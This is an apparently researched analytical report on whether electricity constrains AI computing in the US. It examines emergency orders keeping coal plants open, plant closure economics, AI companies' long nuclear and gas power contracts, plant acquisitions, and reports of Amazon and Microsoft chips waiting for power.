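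Bittle reported that Campbell has generated less under the orders than it did a year earlier. The orders direct MISO to run the plant only when its electricity is cheaper than the alternatives, so lower output suggests that either cheaper electricity was available more often or the plant was out of service more often. If the Midwest had been short of energy all year, Campbell should have run as much as it could.

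The Department replies that the plant's purpose is to be available when demand is high and there is little wind or sun. FOX 17's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant to remain available* describes the latest order as a requirement that the plant be able to operate when the grid needs it in an emergency. This is a reasonable answer to the point about output, because a backup plant can be useful even if it rarely runs.

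Some evidence supports this. Coal plants clearly can help in a crisis. In the week of Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, coal generation outside Alaska and Hawaii rose 31 percent from the week before, and gas generation rose 14 percent, according to EIA's *Coal-fired generation rose to meet demand during Winter Storm Fern* (2026). The Department also points out that MISO issued grid alerts on at least 40 of the 69 days between 11 June and 18 August 2025, and that a survey by MISO and its member states projected a capacity deficit of 1.4 GW in 2027 and 8.2 GW by 2030.

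But an alert is a warning that conditions are tight, and operators have other ways to respond. According to Utility Dive, the court heard that MISO could import electricity, ask owners to delay maintenance, or pay customers to cut their demand. Part of Campbell also contributed little. Argus Media reports that two of its three units supplied power in every month after the first order, but the third used more electricity than it sent out in November 2025 and January 2026, so it can have run only briefly, if at all, in the month of the storm.

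Finding out whether MISO needed Campbell would require subtracting the plant's output from the supply available in the tightest hours. If the remaining supply still covered demand and the required reserves, the grid could have managed without the plant. Energy Secretary Chris Wright says Campbell's availability has prevented blackouts. Environmental groups quoted in CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* say there is no evidence that it has.

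Consumers Energy put the net cost of keeping the Campbell coal plant open at $80 million through September 2025, according to The Independent's *Trump administration extends order keeping Michigan coal online past closure date*. By 30 June 2026, the net cost had reached $259 million, after deducting the $239 million the plant earned from MISO's markets, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*. Market revenue covered slightly less than half of the total cost, and customers across much of the Midwest pay the rest.

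Over the thirteen months since the plant's planned closing date, the net cost works out at about $240 million a year:

240,000,000 ÷ (1,331 × 365) = $494 per MW per day

PJM's capped price is about $330, and it estimated a price of $555 for 2028/29 without the cap. Campbell's cost is therefore comparable to what a grid operator short of capacity might pay, although PJM pays only for the share of a plant's capacity that it considers dependable.

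Another way to judge the cost is by how many hours of blackouts the plant would have to prevent. Suppose avoiding a blackout is worth $10,000 for each megawatt-hour customers would have lost. At full output, Campbell could then save customers $13.3 million an hour, and it would have to do so for 18 hours every year to justify $240 million. A grid near the usual reliability standard of one day in ten years would not need Campbell that often, so the order looks like expensive insurance unless the Midwest is much closer to a shortage than MISO thought when it approved the closure.

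For AI companies the same sum would be small. At 1.75 kW per chip, 1,331 MW would run about 760,000 H100s and their supporting equipment. The net cost is roughly $315 a year per chip, while each H100 was losing $8,000 of value a year on the 2024 estimate. If a data centre in western Michigan had been waiting only for dependable generation, its owner could easily have afforded to keep Campbell open. However, Consumers Energy planned the closure in 2021, before the AI boom, and a regulated utility cannot simply sell a plant's capacity to the highest bidder.

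### Why an owner closes a plant when power is scarce

Many old coal plants don't work properly, are expensive to keep, or earn their owners less than they are worth to the grid, so owners may close them even when electricity is in short supply.

An owner first has to consider how much the plant earns after paying for fuel. With Appalachian coal at about $36 per megawatt-hour and wholesale electricity outside Texas at the $48 that EIA forecasts for 2027, the difference is $12. If the two Schahfer units ran at the coal fleet's 2025 average of 48.7 percent, they would earn a margin of:

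722 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.487 × $12 = $37 million a year

This is only a rough guide, because delivered coal prices vary and plants run more in hours when electricity is expensive. The owner still has to pay staff and maintain the plant out of that margin.

Schahfer's Unit 18 has been out of service since July 2025, after part of its turbine failed. Unit 17 supplied electricity in early 2026, then shut down for maintenance in March. Both were still offline in September, according to Indiana Public Media's *Indiana coal retirements delayed again as utilities seek to recover costs* (2026). The president of NIPSCO, the utility that owns them, told state regulators that the units could need more than $100 million of investment, which is nearly three years of the margin above. NIPSCO has also asked to recover about $38 million in net costs for the first quarter of 2026. Craig 1 broke down when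 a valve failed 12 days before its planned closure, and its operator repaired it only because of the order.

Planning to close a plant often makes this problem worse, because owners put off maintenance and let fuel contracts run down, and workers leave for other jobs. Today Headline's *States, enviro groups fight Trump plan* notes that reversing a closure at the last minute means paying for deferred repairs, new fuel contracts and rehiring. This may be one reason Campbell costs so much to keep open. If closing it would have saved $600 million over about 15 years, the expected saving was only $40 million a year, a sixth of what the orders now cost. Another likely reason is that Consumers Energy had already arranged replacements, so customers are paying for both.

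**Pollution rules.** Craig 1's closing date came from a haze-reduction plan that Colorado's air quality commission adopted in 2016. A high electricity price does not remove a legal deadline. Pollution rules are becoming less of a problem for owners, at least at federal level. The Environmental Protection Agency has repealed limits on power plants' greenhouse gas emissions, and an owner that breaks an environmental rule to comply with a 202(c) order is exempt from penalties.

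**Regulated returns.** Many coal plants belong to utilities whose profits depend on how much they have invested. Regulators let a utility charge customers for fuel only at cost, but allow it a return on money it has invested in plants and not yet recovered. An old plant that customers have mostly paid off earns the utility little. Replacing it with a $1 billion gas plant, at an allowed return of 10 percent, would earn the utility $100 million in the first year. The utility may prefer to close the old plant even if keeping it would be cheaper for customers, which is one reason regulators review such plans. The same incentive can favour expensive upgrades to old plants. West Virginia's governor says Appalachian Power will spend $7.5 billion upgrading its coal plants through 2050.

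**Payments for availability.** The $37 million margin excludes capacity payments, which plants receive for being available at peak. At PJM's price of $325 per MW per day, a plant of Schahfer's size could earn up to $86 million a year from these payments, more than twice its energy margin. Schahfer is in MISO's territory and would not receive that price, but the comparison shows how a shortage at peak can give an owner reason to keep a plant that would lose money from selling electricity alone.

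A coal plant's site also has land, water and a grid connection big enough for hundreds of megawatts. A new power plant elsewhere may wait years for a connection, and reusing an existing one can avoid much of that delay. At Intermountain, the new gas plant began operating as the coal units were closing. At Centralia, the owner wants to burn gas in the existing unit. A data centre could draw power through the same substation and lines, although engineers would have to check that the grid can deliver enough power to the site.

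If AI companies lack grid connections, a coal plant may be worth more closed than open, because its connection could serve a cheaper plant or a new customer. A closure would then be a result of the shortage rather than evidence against one.

Owners and regulators had also decided on most of the closures due in 2025 years earlier. NiSource, NIPSCO's parent company, began moving away from coal in 2018. A closure in 2025 may therefore reflect what the plant's owner expected of the market before anyone was planning gigawatt data centres.

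### Closures and delays without the orders

If the five plants ordered to stay open had closed on schedule, owners would have retired 5.8 GW of coal capacity in 2025, more than in 2024 but less than the earlier average of 9.8 GW. The orders are therefore why retirements fell to their lowest level in 15 years. Operators chose to keep another 2.7 GW open, almost a third of the capacity they had originally planned to retire.

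S&P Global's data suggest that voluntary delays were larger than EIA's figures indicate. Early in 2025 S&P Global counted nearly 14 GW of coal closures due that year, and by early December its count had fallen to about 8.5 GW. That drop does not include Campbell, the only coal plant under an order at the time, because S&P Global had not yet removed it from the total. The two sources may differ because they compile their lists of planned closures differently.

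S&P Global also lowered its figure for coal capacity due to close in 2028 from nearly 18 GW to 13.7 GW during 2025. This is better evidence than the total for any single year, because a 90-day order cannot directly explain a change to closures planned three years ahead. Its analysts' explanation is consistent with a shortage at peak demand. One of them, Tanya Peevey, expects coal plants to run less often but remain necessary for reliability. An owner who feared a shortage of energy over the whole year would expect the plants to run more.

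Federal policy affects even these voluntary decisions. In June 2026 the administration announced nearly $700 million to support coal plants and coal exports. Some owners may also postpone a closure because they expect a federal order to stay open, and NiSource said in November 2025 that it was preparing for one. The appeals court warned that keeping a plant open outside the normal market can lower capacity prices and discourage investment in new plants. Lower prices would also make other old plants more likely to close.

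The owners' reactions to the orders are evidence against a severe shortage. CenterPoint, which owns Culley 2, asked the Department to let its order expire and called the unit an "inefficient and increasingly unreliable asset." Tri-State, which operates Craig, said its studies showed that it would have enough resources without Unit 1. Egan notes that NiSource still intended to close Schahfer, even though planned data centres were the main reason for a 45 percent increase in its investment plans. NiSource apparently preferred to serve the new demand from data centres with new plants.

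A company can postpone a closure at little cost while it waits to see how many data centres arrive, so a short delay is weak evidence of how long it expects power to be scarce. Cancelling a closure is a stronger commitment. Excluding the orders, owners cancelled about 1.6 GW of closures in 2025, including those due in 2027, which is less than 1 percent of the coal fleet. Appalachian Power intends to spend billions of dollars to run old plants for another 25 years. That is a stronger commitment still, although a regulated utility spends largely its customers' money.

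## Do AI companies and investors sign long power contracts or buy power plants?

They do both. Between September 2024 and October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the data centre company CyrusOne signed contracts for about 13 GW from American power plants, most of it nuclear. Since the start of 2025, power producers have also agreed to pay about $47 billion for existing gas plants and the companies that own them. These deals suggest that buyers expect electricity to become somewhat more expensive. The deals are weaker evidence that electricity limits AI computing, because more than three quarters of the contracted capacity was already running and most of the contracts do not help connect a data centre to the grid.

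A data centre company that expects electricity to become scarce can fix today's price for 20 years, and an investor who expects the same can buy a power plant now and sell its output for more later. Both lose money if they are wrong, so their deals are better evidence of what they believe than their speeches are.

But every contract also has a seller, who would do better to wait if prices were certain to rise. Suppose both sides expect wholesale electricity to average $60 per megawatt-hour, but the buyer worries about paying $100 and the plant's owner worries about getting only $35. Both would be glad to sign at about $60, although neither expects the price to rise. The existence of a contract is therefore only weak evidence of expected scarcity, much weaker than the agreed price.

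### The main contracts

| Date | Buyer | Seller and plant | GW | Years | New, restarted or running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | Microsoft | Constellation, Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania | 0.84 | 20 | Restart, due in 2028 |
| June 2025 | Meta | Constellation, Clinton, Illinois | 1.12 | 20 | Running, except for 0.03 GW |
| June 2025 | Amazon | Talen, Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | 1.92 | 17 | Running |
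| Sept 2025 | Amazon | Vistra, Comanche Peak, Texas | 1.20 | 20 | Running |
| Oct 2025 | Google | NextEra, Duane Arnold, Iowa | about 0.6 | 25 | Restart |
| Jan 2026 | Meta | Vistra, three plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania | 2.61 | 20 | 2.18 GW running, 0.43 GW new by 2034 |
| Feb 2026 | CyrusOne | Constellation, Freestone gas plant, Texas | 0.38 | Not stated | Running |
| Sept 2026 | Amazon | Constellation, Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | 0.69 | 20 | 0.50 GW running, 0.19 GW new by 2032 |
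| Oct 2026 | Google | Constellation, 11 reactors in PJM | 0.89 | 20 | New, from 2028 to 2032 |
| Oct 2026 | Google | Constellation, no particular plant in PJM | 2.70 | 15 | Running |

Amazon's contract with Talen is the only one in the table with a public value, about $18 billion.

The sellers' own announcements confirm most of these terms. Constellation (2024) says it will restart Three Mile Island Unit 1, which closed for economic reasons in 2019, and sell the energy to Microsoft. Constellation (2025) and Vistra (2026) give details of their contracts with Meta, and Talen Energy (2025) does the same for Amazon. Vistra did not at first name the buyer of Comanche Peak's power, but its chief executive identified it as Amazon in February 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants* (2026).

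Of the 13 GW, about 10 GW comes from plants already running. The other 3 GW comes from the two restarts and from uprates, which let an existing reactor produce more. Most of it should arrive between 2028 and 2034. By comparison, American data centres may add 10 to 20 GW of peak demand every year from 2027 to 2030.

The table leaves out deals that depend on unbuilt plants. The largest is Microsoft's 2024 agreement with Brookfield for more than 10.5 GW of renewables, which the Los Angeles Times' *Meta signs multi-gigawatt nuclear deals to power AI data centers* (2026) values at up to $17 billion. Meta has also backed new reactors from two start-ups, Oklo and TerraPower. These deals could eventually add a lot of generation, but solar farms supply little during the evening hours, when some grids are now most at risk. The first reactors would start in 2030 at the earliest.

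### What a contract with a running plant adds

When a company contracts with a plant that is already running, the plant produces the same amount of electricity as before. Suppose a grid has 100 GW of dependable capacity and a peak demand of 98 GW. Three data centres then connect, each drawing 1 GW, and each owner signs a 20-year contract with a different 1 GW reactor already on the grid. The contracts fix the price the owners pay, but peak demand rises to 101 GW and capacity stays at 100 GW, so the grid is 1 GW short whether or not the owners sign.

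Many contracts do not deliver electricity to the buyer. *Constellation and Meta PPA*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, calls Meta's deal for the Clinton plant a virtual power purchase agreement. Under a typical contract of this type, the plant sells its output on the wholesale market, and one company pays the other the difference between the market price and an agreed price. If the agreed price were $80 per megawatt-hour, Meta would pay Constellation $20 for each megawatt-hour sold at $60 and receive $20 for each one sold at $100. Meta's data centres would still buy their electricity from local suppliers. The contract protects Meta from high electricity prices but gives it no stronger claim to a grid connection.

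A contract does help the grid if the plant would otherwise have closed. Clinton's previous owner threatened to close it in 2017, and the state subsidy that saved it runs out in mid-2027. NBC Los Angeles' *Constellation Energy rallies 15% on Meta nuclear power deal* reports that the plant was in danger of closing early without Meta's backing. Wade and Griffin's *Meta to buy nuclear power from Constellation as AI demand soars* quotes Meta's head of energy, Urvi Parekh, as saying "It was not clear who would buy electricity from this power plant". She presumably meant at a price that would justify long-term investment, since any plant can sell on the wholesale market. Even so, if AI companies were desperate for generation, a reactor that can supply 1.1 GW day and night should not have been short of buyers in June 2025.

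Vistra makes a similar argument about its three plants, which were heading for retirement in 2020. But Vistra agreed to buy them in 2023, long before Meta's contract, and none of their licences expires before 2036. The contract may keep them open in the 2040s, but it is unlikely to affect how much they generate before 2030.

Uprates and restarts are different because they add electricity, and their costs reveal something about the prices that buyers will accept. Google and Constellation put the investment behind Google's 890 MW at more than $4.3 billion, or at least $4,800 per kilowatt. If Constellation needs a return of 10 percent a year and the new capacity runs 91 percent of the time, like the American nuclear fleet in 2025, the capital alone costs:

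$430 million ÷ (890 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.91) = $61 per megawatt-hour

Fuel and staff cost extra. EIA expects wholesale electricity outside Texas to average $48 per megawatt-hour in 2027, so Constellation probably wouldn't make this investment based on that price alone. Low-interest government loans could lower the cost. Three weeks after the Google deal, the Department of Energy conditionally offered Constellation a loan of up to $5 billion for uprates at eight plants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Constellation Q3 updates*.

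Restarting Three Mile Island is cheaper. Wade and Griffin put the cost at $1.6 billion, or about $1,900 per kilowatt. But the United States has very few closed reactors that could restart, so this option will soon run out.

### What the contract prices imply

A 20-year power contract between two companies with billions of dollars at stake, if its price is public, is better evidence of the market's long-term price expectations than electricity futures are. Few companies trade electricity for delivery more than three or four years ahead, so a quoted futures price for 2035 may be based on very few trades.

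The price of Amazon's contract with Talen can be estimated from its value. Utility Dive reports that Talen expects about $18 billion of revenue over the life of the contract. Deliveries rise gradually, to between 840 and 1,200 MW in 2029 and between 1,680 and 1,920 MW in 2032. Using the higher figures, a steady increase between those years and no deliveries before 2029, the total comes to:

(1.20 + 1.44 + 1.68 + 11 × 1.92) GW × 8.76 = 223 TWh

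Dividing $18 billion by 223 TWh gives an average price of $81 per megawatt-hour. Deliveries before 2029 would reduce this figure, and a slower increase in deliveries would raise it. If Amazon took the full 1,920 MW for all 17 years, the price would be $63, which is a firm lower limit.

Two other sources suggest similar prices. RTO Insider's *Feds Boost Constellation Nuclear Plans with $840M PPA* reports that the US government's purchasing agency agreed to pay Constellation $840 million for more than 10 million megawatt-hours, or less than $84 per megawatt-hour. Federal office buildings have no AI chips sitting idle for lack of electricity, so an AI company's willingness to pay about $80 does not show unusual urgency. ZeroHedge's *Google Plugs Into Constellation's Nuclear Reactors As PJM's "Bring Your Own Power" Era Arrives* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that used a premium of $20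 to $50 above the minimum that a federal tax credit guarantees nuclear plants. That minimum is roughly $40 to $45, so the contracts would cost between $60 and $95 per megawatt-hour.

A fair comparison should include capacity as well as energy. At PJM's capped capacity price for 2027/28, capacity for a constant supply of power adds about $14 per megawatt-hour to EIA's $48 for energy, for a total of $62. The $80 contract therefore looks about 30 percent more expensive.

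Most of that difference could be inflation. Talen would deliver half of the contract's electricity after about 2036. With inflation of 2 percent a year, $80 in 2036 is worth $67 in 2027, only 8 percent more than $62. Amazon may also be paying extra because the electricity is carbon-free. Even the top of Goldman's range, $95, would imply a real increase of about 28 percent by 2036.

These calculations are rough. EIA's $48 is an average for most of the country, and electricity in PJM may cost more, which would make the implied increase even smaller. But the estimate comes from a contract signed in June 2025, and newer ones may be more expensive. Still, the prices do not suggest that either side expects electricity to cost two or three times as much as it does now.

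Less is public about long-term prices in Texas, where Vistra has not disclosed what Amazon will pay for power from Comanche Peak. EIA's normal forecast for 2027 is about $47, close to the average elsewhere, but its high-demand case is nearly $84. Constellation's managers sounded relaxed about the near term when investors asked about Texas in mid-2026. They said batteries were arriving faster than new demand and that they had expected the resulting pressure on prices, according to *Constellation Energy Corp (CEG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), StatementDog's transcript and summary of the call. They expected supply and demand to balance as companies finished their data centres.

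### Who is buying power plants

Power producers and investment firms have bought most of the plants, and AI companies have bought hardly any. The table gives the buyers' announced prices, which include debt except in Google's case. Google's price covers only the cash, and Google also took on Intersect's debt.

| Agreed | Buyer | What it bought | Price | Per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Vistra | Energy Harbor, with 4.0 GW of nuclear plants | $3.43 billion | $850, plus shares |
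| Jan 2025 | Constellation | Calpine, with about 27 GW, mostly gas | $26.6 billion | about $1,000 |
| May 2025 | NRG | 13 GW of gas plants from LS Power, and a business that pays customers to cut demand | $12 billion | about $920 |
| July 2025 | Talen | Two gas plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio, 2.9 GW | $3.8 billion | about $1,300 |
| Dec 2025 | Google | Intersect Power, a developer of energy projects | $4.75 billion, plus debt | Most projects not yet built |
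| Jan 2026 | Vistra | Cogentrix, with ten gas plants, about 5.5 GW | $4.7 billion | about $850 |

The figure for Energy Harbor is too low because Vistra also gave the sellers a 15 percent stake in a new subsidiary. The gas plants are easier to compare with each other. Buyers paid about $850 to $1,300 per kilowatt for them, whereas a director at the investment firm Carlyle put the cost of a new gas plant at over $3,000 per kilowatt in 2026.

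The gap makes buying an old plant look like a bargain, and it is also evidence about expected prices. If investors were sure that the country needed many new gas plants, they would expect electricity and capacity prices to rise until a new plant could earn a normal return. Owners of existing plants would receive the same prices. With a required return of 10 percent a year, a plant that costs $3,000 per kilowatt must earn:

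$3,000 × 0.10 ÷ 365 = $0.82 per kilowatt per day, or $822 per megawatt per day

That is after paying for fuel, staff and repairs. A plant bought for $1,000 per kilowatt needs only $274 per megawatt-day. PJM's capped capacity price, which plants receive for being available, is about $330. A buyer of an old plant could therefore nearly make its return from these payments at today's level, even if the shortage doesn't get worse. Any profit from selling electricity would be extra.

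Old plants should be somewhat cheaper anyway, because they burn more fuel, need more repairs and will close sooner. The shorter life has a limited effect, since at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, 20 years of steady income is worth 87 percent as much as 40 years. The price of new plants has also risen quickly, and buyers agreed most of the deals in the table before the Carlyle estimate. Some new plants also cost less than $3,000 per kilowatt. Vistra expects to add 860 MW of gas units at an existing Texas site for about $950 million, or $1,100 per kilowatt, according to Particle.news' *Vistra OKs 860 MW Permian Gas Build*. Utility Dive quotes Vistra as saying the expansion would serve West Texas, particularly its oil and gas industries.

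Even so, buyers of existing plants seem to doubt that prices will rise high enough, for long enough, to pay for many new ones. They may expect governments to limit prices first. Governors of states in the PJM region have already obtained one cap on capacity prices, and an investor who pays $2,500 per kilowatt for an existing plant would lose heavily if another cap followed.

Private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, have both bought and sold power plants. ArcLight bought a 484 MW gas plant in Middletown, Ohio, according to Delaware Valley Journal. Energy Capital Partners sold Calpine to Constellation but took much of the price in Constellation shares, so it remained exposed to future electricity prices. LS Power sold 13 GW to NRG and then bought about 4.4 GW from Constellation. The 4.4 GW figure comes from Henry Fund (2026), a student-run investment fund at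 the University of Iowa. A firm that was certain of a long and severe shortage would not have sold a fleet of gas plants for cash in 2025.

Shareholders have been even more doubtful. Constellation's shares had fallen more than 30 percent in 2026 by the time it announced the Amazon deal, according to Asianet Newsable's *CEG Stock Rises Overnight*. Goldman, as quoted by ZeroHedge, found that shares in the main independent power producers were about 30 percent lower than a year earlier. If Goldman's forecasts were right, free cash flow per share in 2027 would be about 12 percent of that lower share price, a high return for an industry whose product is supposedly scarce. The shares had risen enormously in the previous two years, so the fall may only mean that investors had been too optimistic. Constellation's shares then rose more than 13 percent on the day of the Google deal, which suggests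 that investors had been worried about a lack of customers.

No large AI company appears to have bought a working coal plant. In the nearest case, a small one, the Bitcoin mining company Bitfarms took over a rival in 2025 that owned two Pennsylvania plants burning waste coal. It has since planned AI data centres in the area. AI companies have good reasons to avoid coal, including their climate pledges and the poor condition of many plants. Still, many coal plants have spare capacity, and some owners are trying to close theirs. A company held back only by a lack of generation could probably have bought a coal plant cheaply.

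### Reasons to sign that have little to do with scarcity

Part of the demand for nuclear power comes from companies' clean-energy pledges and would exist even if electricity were plentiful. Microsoft said the Three Mile Island contract would help match its data centres' electricity use with carbon-free energy, and it had already signed a smaller deal with Constellation in 2023 for a Virginia data centre. According to Constellation, Meta is buying Clinton's clean energy attributes, the right to count the plant's output as carbon-free, to help match all of its electricity use with clean energy.

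Climate pledges cannot explain contracts with gas plants. CyrusOne will buy electricity from a gas plant in Texas, and the utility Entergy plans at least three new gas plants for Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. These deals are better evidence that buyers need dependable electricity soon, because a company would have little other reason to accept the emissions.

Buyers and sellers also use long contracts to reduce risk. Constellation says the Calvert Cliffs agreement will help Amazon manage its energy costs. Talen says its contract will "significantly decrease" its market risk and make it less dependent on the federal tax credit. Constellation can use the promise of steady income to raise money for uprates and licence renewals.

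Companies outside AI also sign long power contracts. Constellation (2026) announced that Walmart agreed in June 2026 to buy 176 MW from the Dresden nuclear plant in Illinois for two 15-year terms starting in 2029. This was one of several contracts, totalling about 920 MW, that Constellation signed that quarter, according to American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*. Constellation did not name the other customers. About 890 MW of the 920 MW comes from plants already running, and deliveries begin between 2029 and 2032.

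Some deals are closer to options, which give the buyer the right, but not the obligation, to purchase later. The Decoder's *Meta bets big on nuclear power with 6.6 gigawatt expansion plan* reports that Meta has a development agreement with TerraPower for two reactors and rights to the energy from up to six more by 2035. Suppose such a right costs $20 million and would save Meta $500 million if electricity became very scarce. Buying it makes sense if the chance of such scarcity is above 4 percent. Headlines that count all eight reactors as orders therefore present a low-cost precaution as a forecast. Meta has made more of a commitment to Oklo. Power Magazine's *Meta Locks In Up to 6.6 GW of Nuclear Power* reports that Meta is paying in advance to help Oklo obtain fuel and start work at the site.

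Proposed rules are another motive for buying power. Reuters' *Google signs massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy in US* describes the deal as a response to a proposal by PJM's management that new data centres either bring their own power or accept that the grid operator can cut them off at times of peak demand. ZeroHedge quotes a Goldman analyst as saying that the rule would apply to sites of 50 MW or more that start up after 1 June 2027, and that only new capacity would count. On that description, Google could count the 890 MW of uprates but not the 2,700 MW from Constellation's running plants. Google's purchase of new capacity is therefore good evidence that PJM is short of power at peak, but Google may have been motivated more by the regulation it expects than by the electricity prices it expects.

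Uncertainty about these rules could also explain why so few deals appeared for much of 2026. Goldman counted no large data centre contract with an independent power producer between January and late September. One of its analysts thought unclear rules could make data centre companies less willing to sign. Vistra still had up to 3.2 GW of nuclear capacity available for long contracts in February 2026, including about 200 MW of possible uprates. It may have held some of this capacity back for a better price.

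Finally, limits on ownership make plant purchases harder to interpret. Federal regulators worry that a producer with too many plants in one region could hold back output to raise prices. They allowed Constellation to buy Calpine only if it sold several gas plants, and Constellation was still completing those sales in October 2026. The companies that know most about electricity prices therefore cannot always buy as many plants as they want. In much of the country, regulated utilities own the plants and cannot freely sell them to an AI company, so the small number of plants AI companies own is weak evidence that they do not want more.

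### Why expensive power and limited computing are different questions

An AI company that has power for all of its chips may still buy a long contract because it expects electricity to cost 10 or 30 percent more. The extra cost would not change how much computing it builds, since another $20 per megawatt-hour adds only about $300 a year to the cost of running an H100.

If a lack of electricity were keeping chips switched off, their owner could afford far more than the contracts cost. An H100 that would earn $9,800 a year, just enough to break even on the 2024 estimate, could justify paying up to that amount for a year's electricity:

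$9,800 ÷ 15.3 MWh = about $640 per megawatt-hour

This is eight times the estimated price of the Talen contract. The price may be so far below what an AI company can afford because enough sellers are competing, which would mean generation is not yet very scarce. Or a contract may not provide what the company lacks, in which case even a company with thousands of idle chips would not pay much for one.

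The second explanation fits most of the contracts. A company that buys Clinton's or Calvert Cliffs' output still has to wait for a utility to connect its data centre, and once it is connected, the company can buy electricity without a 20-year contract. The delivery dates also support this explanation, because the power would arrive too late to help a company with unused chips in a warehouse today. Amazon's full supply from Talen may not arrive until 2032, and Meta's supply from Davis-Besse begins in December 2027.

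Only three of the contracts in the table, for about 3.5 GW of the 13 GW, involve a data centre beside the plant or a new site included in the deal. Constellation's agreement with CyrusOne covers both connecting and supplying a new data centre next to the Freestone gas plant, according to Calpine's *Constellation and CyrusOne Announce Agreement to Support New Data Center Facility* (2026). Amazon plans a new facility to use the 1,200 MW from Comanche Peak. At Susquehanna, Amazon bought a data centre campus next to the reactors in 2024, hoping to take more power directly from the plant. FERC rejected the increase that November, and Amazon and Talen rearranged the supply to pass through the public grid after the local utility upgraded its lines.

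At Susquehanna, Amazon could not simply take more electricity from the nuclear plant next door, even though the reactors were running, Talen wanted to sell and Amazon had the money. Investors see value in sites with electricity already arranged. Silver Lake, a private equity firm, put $400 million into such "powered land", which it intends to sell to data centre owners.

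## Why do chips wait for power while plants run below capacity?

Chips mostly wait because electricity cannot yet reach their data centres or because the data centres are unfinished. Amazon and Microsoft have both had AI chips that they could not switch on, which is the strongest evidence so far that power limits computing. But a lack of power lines, transformers or electricians can delay chips just as a lack of power plants can, and most of the public evidence suggests that the cause is something other than plants.

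### Amazon's racks in storage

In October 2026 Business Insider reported, citing internal emails from August, that Amazon was storing Nvidia server racks because some of its American data centres lacked the electricity to run them. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) says that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, expected to receive about $5 billion of racks in August and about $3 billion a month afterwards. *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (Infobae, 2026) reports that some sites had floor space for more racks but no power for them. One team complained that it had no clear forecast for installing the arriving racks.

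An Amazon spokesperson called it "best business practice" to keep finished hardware close to where it will be used and denied that AWS lacked an overall plan for deploying it, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*.

The $5 billion is the value of expected deliveries, not of idle chips. Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* notes that nobody has published the number of racks in storage, their value or how long they wait. Amazon used to take ownership of a finished rack once it had reached a data centre, but now does so earlier, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). Some racks that now count as Amazon's stock would previously have been a supplier's. The change could also have caused a one-off increase in deliveries, which might be why the August figure is higher than the later ones.

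The value of the racks in storage depends on how long they stay there:

value in storage = monthly deliveries × share that has to wait × average wait in months

With deliveries of $3 billion a month, Amazon would have $4.5 billion of racks in storage if every rack waited six weeks, or if a quarter waited six months and the rest went straight into service. The emails, as reported, are consistent with both cases, but the first would be ordinary logistics and the second would mean that some sites had serious problems.

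It also helps to convert the money into power. Nvidia does not publish a price for these racks, so assume $4 million each. Then $5 billion buys 1,250 racks. Each holds 72 GPUs and can draw up to 142 kW, according to IBTimes UK, and Epoch AI's allowance for cooling, lighting and electrical losses adds 40 percent:

1,250 × 142 kW × 1.4 = about 250 MW

At $3 million a rack, the result would be about 330 MW. Either figure is large for one site but small for Amazon, which plans with Nvidia to install two million more GPUs in 2027 and 2028. At that rate, about 83,000 a month, Amazon would take about five weeks to install 90,000 GPUs, the number in 1,250 racks.

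Still, the waiting racks would probably have customers if they were running. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that even $220 billion of capital spending would not provide enough capacity for all the demand in 2026, Báo Mới reports. At sites with floor space, racks on the way and customers waiting, power of some kind is the binding constraint.

Chips can lack power even when the grid has enough. Suppose Amazon designed an older hall for 400 racks of 35 kW each, or 14 MW in total. The same supply can run only 98 of the new racks, so three quarters of the floor would stay empty even if the utility had delivered everything it promised. Filling the hall would take four times as much power, plus the liquid cooling these racks require.

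A shortage of chips can also lead buyers to store them. If Nvidia had plenty of racks to sell, Amazon could order them a few weeks before each site was ready and keep its money until then. Taking them early makes sense if Amazon fears losing its place in the line of buyers. TechRadar's *The gaming GPU shortage might be happening for a reason* reports that Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, thinks Nvidia is making customers over-order to secure their share. His evidence is weak, since he infers this largely from one line in the Business Insider report about competition for scarce components. But it is plausible that Amazon is protecting its place in line, in which case the stored racks are a sign of scarce chips as well as scarce power. Amazon can also afford to hold them. If they lose a fifth of their value each year, like the H100 in the 2024 estimate, a permanent stock of $4.5 billion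 costs Amazon $900 million a year, or about half a percent of AWS's revenue.

Zitron has also estimated that companies across the industry have $200 billion to $300 billion of chips in storage or without power. At $4 million a rack, those chips would need 10 to 15 GW. The five leading AI developers together needed only about 7 GW for all their computing at the end of 2025, and all the AI chips sold worldwide by then needed about 30 GW. A stockpile that large is hard to reconcile with how fast cloud revenue is growing, so the estimate is best treated as a guess. AWS's revenue rose 37 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and chips in storage could not have contributed to that growth.

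### What Nadella said

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a similar problem in late 2025. Asked on a podcast with Sam Altman of OpenAI whether the industry might have too much computing capacity within two or three years, Nadella said his biggest issue was power, and finishing buildings fast enough close to power. He said Microsoft might otherwise have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was his problem today.

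Headlines about Nadella's remark tended to mention the chips but not the buildings. TechRadar, for example, quotes him as saying that Microsoft has the chips in inventory, and describes the obstacle as a shortage of power. But the fuller quotation in Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) ends with "I don't have warm shells to plug into". A shell here is an empty data centre building that already has the necessary infrastructure, including power, according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*.

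A warm shell needs a building, a grid connection and electrical equipment, and a delay in any one of them delays the shell. Nadella's remark is therefore good evidence that chips were not Microsoft's main constraint at the time, but weak evidence about power plants, which he did not mention in that answer. He also did not say how many chips were affected, so we cannot estimate from his remark how much computing Microsoft lost.

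### Idle plants on the wrong side of a line

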